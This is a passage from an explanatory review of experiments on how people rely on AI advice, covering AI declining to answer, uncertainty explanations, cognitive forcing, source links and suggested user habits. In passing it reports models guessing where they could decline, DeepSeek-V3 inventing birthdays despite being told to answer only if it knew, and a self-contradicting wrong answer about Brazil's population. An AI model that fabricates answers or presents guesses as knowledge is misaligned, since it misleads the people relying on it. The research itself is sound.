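Sometimes declining to give advice seems to have kept the self-rated experts open to the AI's advice rather than made them more open to it. When their first answer was poor, they accepted advice about equally often in both groups before the AI had declined anything (60.6% and 56.7%). Later, those whose AI had sometimes declined accepted it 67.2% of the time, while acceptance among those who always got advice fell to 41.4%. These figures come from only 182 decisions.

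The researchers think that a pause gives experts a rest from weighing advice. Self-rated experts reported a mental burden of 2.14 on a scale from 1 to 5 when the AI sometimes declined, compared with 2.64 otherwise. But the researchers estimate that this lighter burden accounts for only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points of extra acceptance.

The experiment can't show whether declining to advise helps people tell good advice from bad, because the advice was always appropriate and the AI declined at random, although participants had read that it would advise when it judged its input to be beneficial. With a less reliable adviser, the same increase in acceptance could lead experts to follow more wrong advice.

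When a model declines to answer, people who can't answer the question themselves lose help that might have been right. Declining also requires a model that can detect which questions it can't answer reliably, but some leading models still guess at such questions more often than they decline.

### Explaining why the model is unsure

A confidence score of 60% doesn't show a reader where the problem lies. An explanation of the doubt, such as a note that two documents disagree, might direct her to it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with 208 people and eight claims from fact-checking websites, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build.

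For each claim, people saw a language model's verdict, a certainty percentage and two documents they could open. One group also read what in the documents had raised or lowered the model's certainty. A second group read an ordinary explanation of the verdict, and a third got no explanation. Everyone then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Gap (points) |
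|---|---|---|---|
| Why the model was unsure | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 |
| Why it reached the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 |

The differences between the groups could all be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that explaining the model's doubts improved people's judgment or made them more cautious. Some participants found the explanations confusing. The one about windmills listed pairs of matching phrases, such as "expended to" and "invested in building", and whether each pair had raised or lowered the model's certainty.

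People in all three groups distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, and the documents are a likely reason. Participants opened them far more often than people in earlier research opened outside links, which was only 10% to 28% of the time. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Warren and colleagues suggest that putting the documents in the same window as the verdict helped. But every group had the documents, so the study can't show how people would have done without them.

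Explanations may also discourage people from reading the documents. Of the people who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% of those who read about the model's uncertainty and 57% of those who read the reasons for its verdict. People who skip the documents lose their best chance of noticing that an explanation is wrong.

The certainty percentages influenced people despite being useless as a guide to which verdicts were right. Warren and colleagues chose the claims so that high certainty was as common for wrong verdicts as for right ones, but people still used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and only 46.5% of those with low certainty.

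### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they can accept its answer, to discourage uncritical deference. The tool might ask them to commit to their own answer first, or make them wait for the advice. Medicine and aviation used similar devices, such as checklists, long before *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tried the idea with AI advice.

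In that experiment, people had to find the ingredient that contributed the most carbohydrates to a meal and replace it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion with an ordinary explanation, and 48% of the time with cognitive forcing. They found the right ingredient in 8% of these cases with explanations and 27% with forcing. People with no AI did better than either group, at 49%.

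Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, accuracy was 57% with forcing and 56% with ordinary explanations. People must therefore have lost about as many right answers by rejecting good advice as they gained by rejecting bad advice. Most of the benefit of forcing came from making people more cautious about the AI's advice, rather than better at telling good advice from bad.

Users also disliked the extra effort. They rated the system as more complex with forcing, and *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) notes that they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Forcing may also help people less if they don't enjoy effortful thinking. When the advice was wrong, people who do enjoy it found the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing, up from 2% with explanations. Among other people, the rate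 rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, everyone committed to an answer first, but on the logic questions those who saw plain advice still followed it 56% of the time when it was wrong.

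Models now often produce a plan and a long draft rather than a single answer, which makes it harder for users to form their own answer beforehand. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, instead asked users questions about the plan. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article, along with plans and drafts from GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a planted error. Before giving their final assessment, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen if a key step failed, and a third did both. A fourth group only clicked "Proceed".

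People who looked for assumptions missed fewer errors than people who answered the "what if" question. But they did not do reliably better than people who only clicked a button, so it is too early to conclude that the assumption question reduces overreliance. The questions did not noticeably increase the mental effort people reported. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so their opinions were a poor guide to which question worked better.

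A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, gave the opposite result. People who looked for assumptions had less than half the odds of judging the work correctly, compared with people who clicked the button. This analysis may contain a mistake, because it also shows people doing better on the tasks with errors, while the unadjusted figures show them doing worse. Both reversals could be explained if someone coded right and wrong judgments backwards. In that case, the adjusted analysis would be good evidence for the assumption question.

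### Links to sources and visible contradictions

Links let people check an answer against a source outside the conversation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard two-choice questions along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

| Shown with the answer | Gave the model's answer when it was right | Gave the model's answer when it was wrong | Gap (points) |
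|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

The gap is negative in the first row because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the model's wrong answers were often the ones people already found plausible. Like George, some participants would have given the same answer without advice. This affects every row, so the rows can still be compared.

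Links alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. This is better evidence that links help people tell right answers from wrong ones than there is for the reminder to verify. Adding an explanation to the links undid much of the benefit when the model was wrong. People then gave the wrong answer 77% of the time, compared with 68% with links alone.

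When the model's answer was wrong and came without an explanation, adding links increased the time people spent on a question from about 0.9 to 1.4 minutes. It also raised their confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a scale from 1 to 7. Links improved people's choices, but they may also have made those who were still wrong more confident.

Most people got this confidence without checking a source, as 189 of the 308 never opened a link. When the model was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a link, compared with 24% if they had links but didn't open any. Even after opening a link, people gave the model's wrong answer in the other 63% of cases. The gap between 37% and 24% may overstate how much opening links helps, since people who open them may be more careful in general.

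The links in this experiment were all real, relevant and mostly accurate. Broken or irrelevant links would presumably help less, and might do harm, since people trusted answers more even when researchers had picked the citations at random.

Kim and colleagues also looked at explanations that contradicted themselves. In one, the model answered "yes" when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not.

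The researchers suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions, both within an answer and between repeated answers to the same question. This might help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their experiment can't show that, because only three explanations contained contradictions and all three supported wrong answers. If a model sometimes contradicts itself while giving a right answer, highlighting the contradiction could lead people to reject right answers too.

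### Habits to adopt

Experiments offer at least partial support for four habits that people can adopt without waiting for better software:

- Open the sources when a mistake would be costly. People who did this in the experiment by Kim and colleagues were more accurate whether the model was right or wrong, although they had chosen for themselves when to look.
- Find out later whether the model was right. Feedback helped people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, as did feedback combined with pay in Shaw and Nave's. In both cases the researchers supplied the answers, whereas a person at home has to look them up.
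- Ask for the best arguments for and against an answer. This looked promising in the study with Indian exam problems, but the groups were small enough that the benefit could be chance.
- Write down an answer before asking, if following bad advice would be worse than missing good advice. The results of *To Trust or to Think* suggest that this reduces the first mistake but increases the second.

Other habits are plausible, but the experiments described here did not test whether they lead to better decisions:

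- Ask the question without revealing which answer you favor. The evidence for this comes from tests of models, not of the people using them.
- Compare the figures in an explanation with its conclusion. This would have exposed the mistake about Brazil, but nobody told participants to do it.
- Ask again in a new conversation. If the answers differ, the model is probably guessing. If they match, it may still be repeating a mistake.
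- Choose a model that often admits it doesn't know. Telling a model to answer only if it knows may not be enough, since DeepSeek-V3 made up birthdays despite that instruction.
- Decide in advance what result would make you give up the answer, which might have saved Schwartz from relying on *Varghese*.

Training in how to use a model may not replace these habits, since it did not help the Boston consultants with the misleading brand case.
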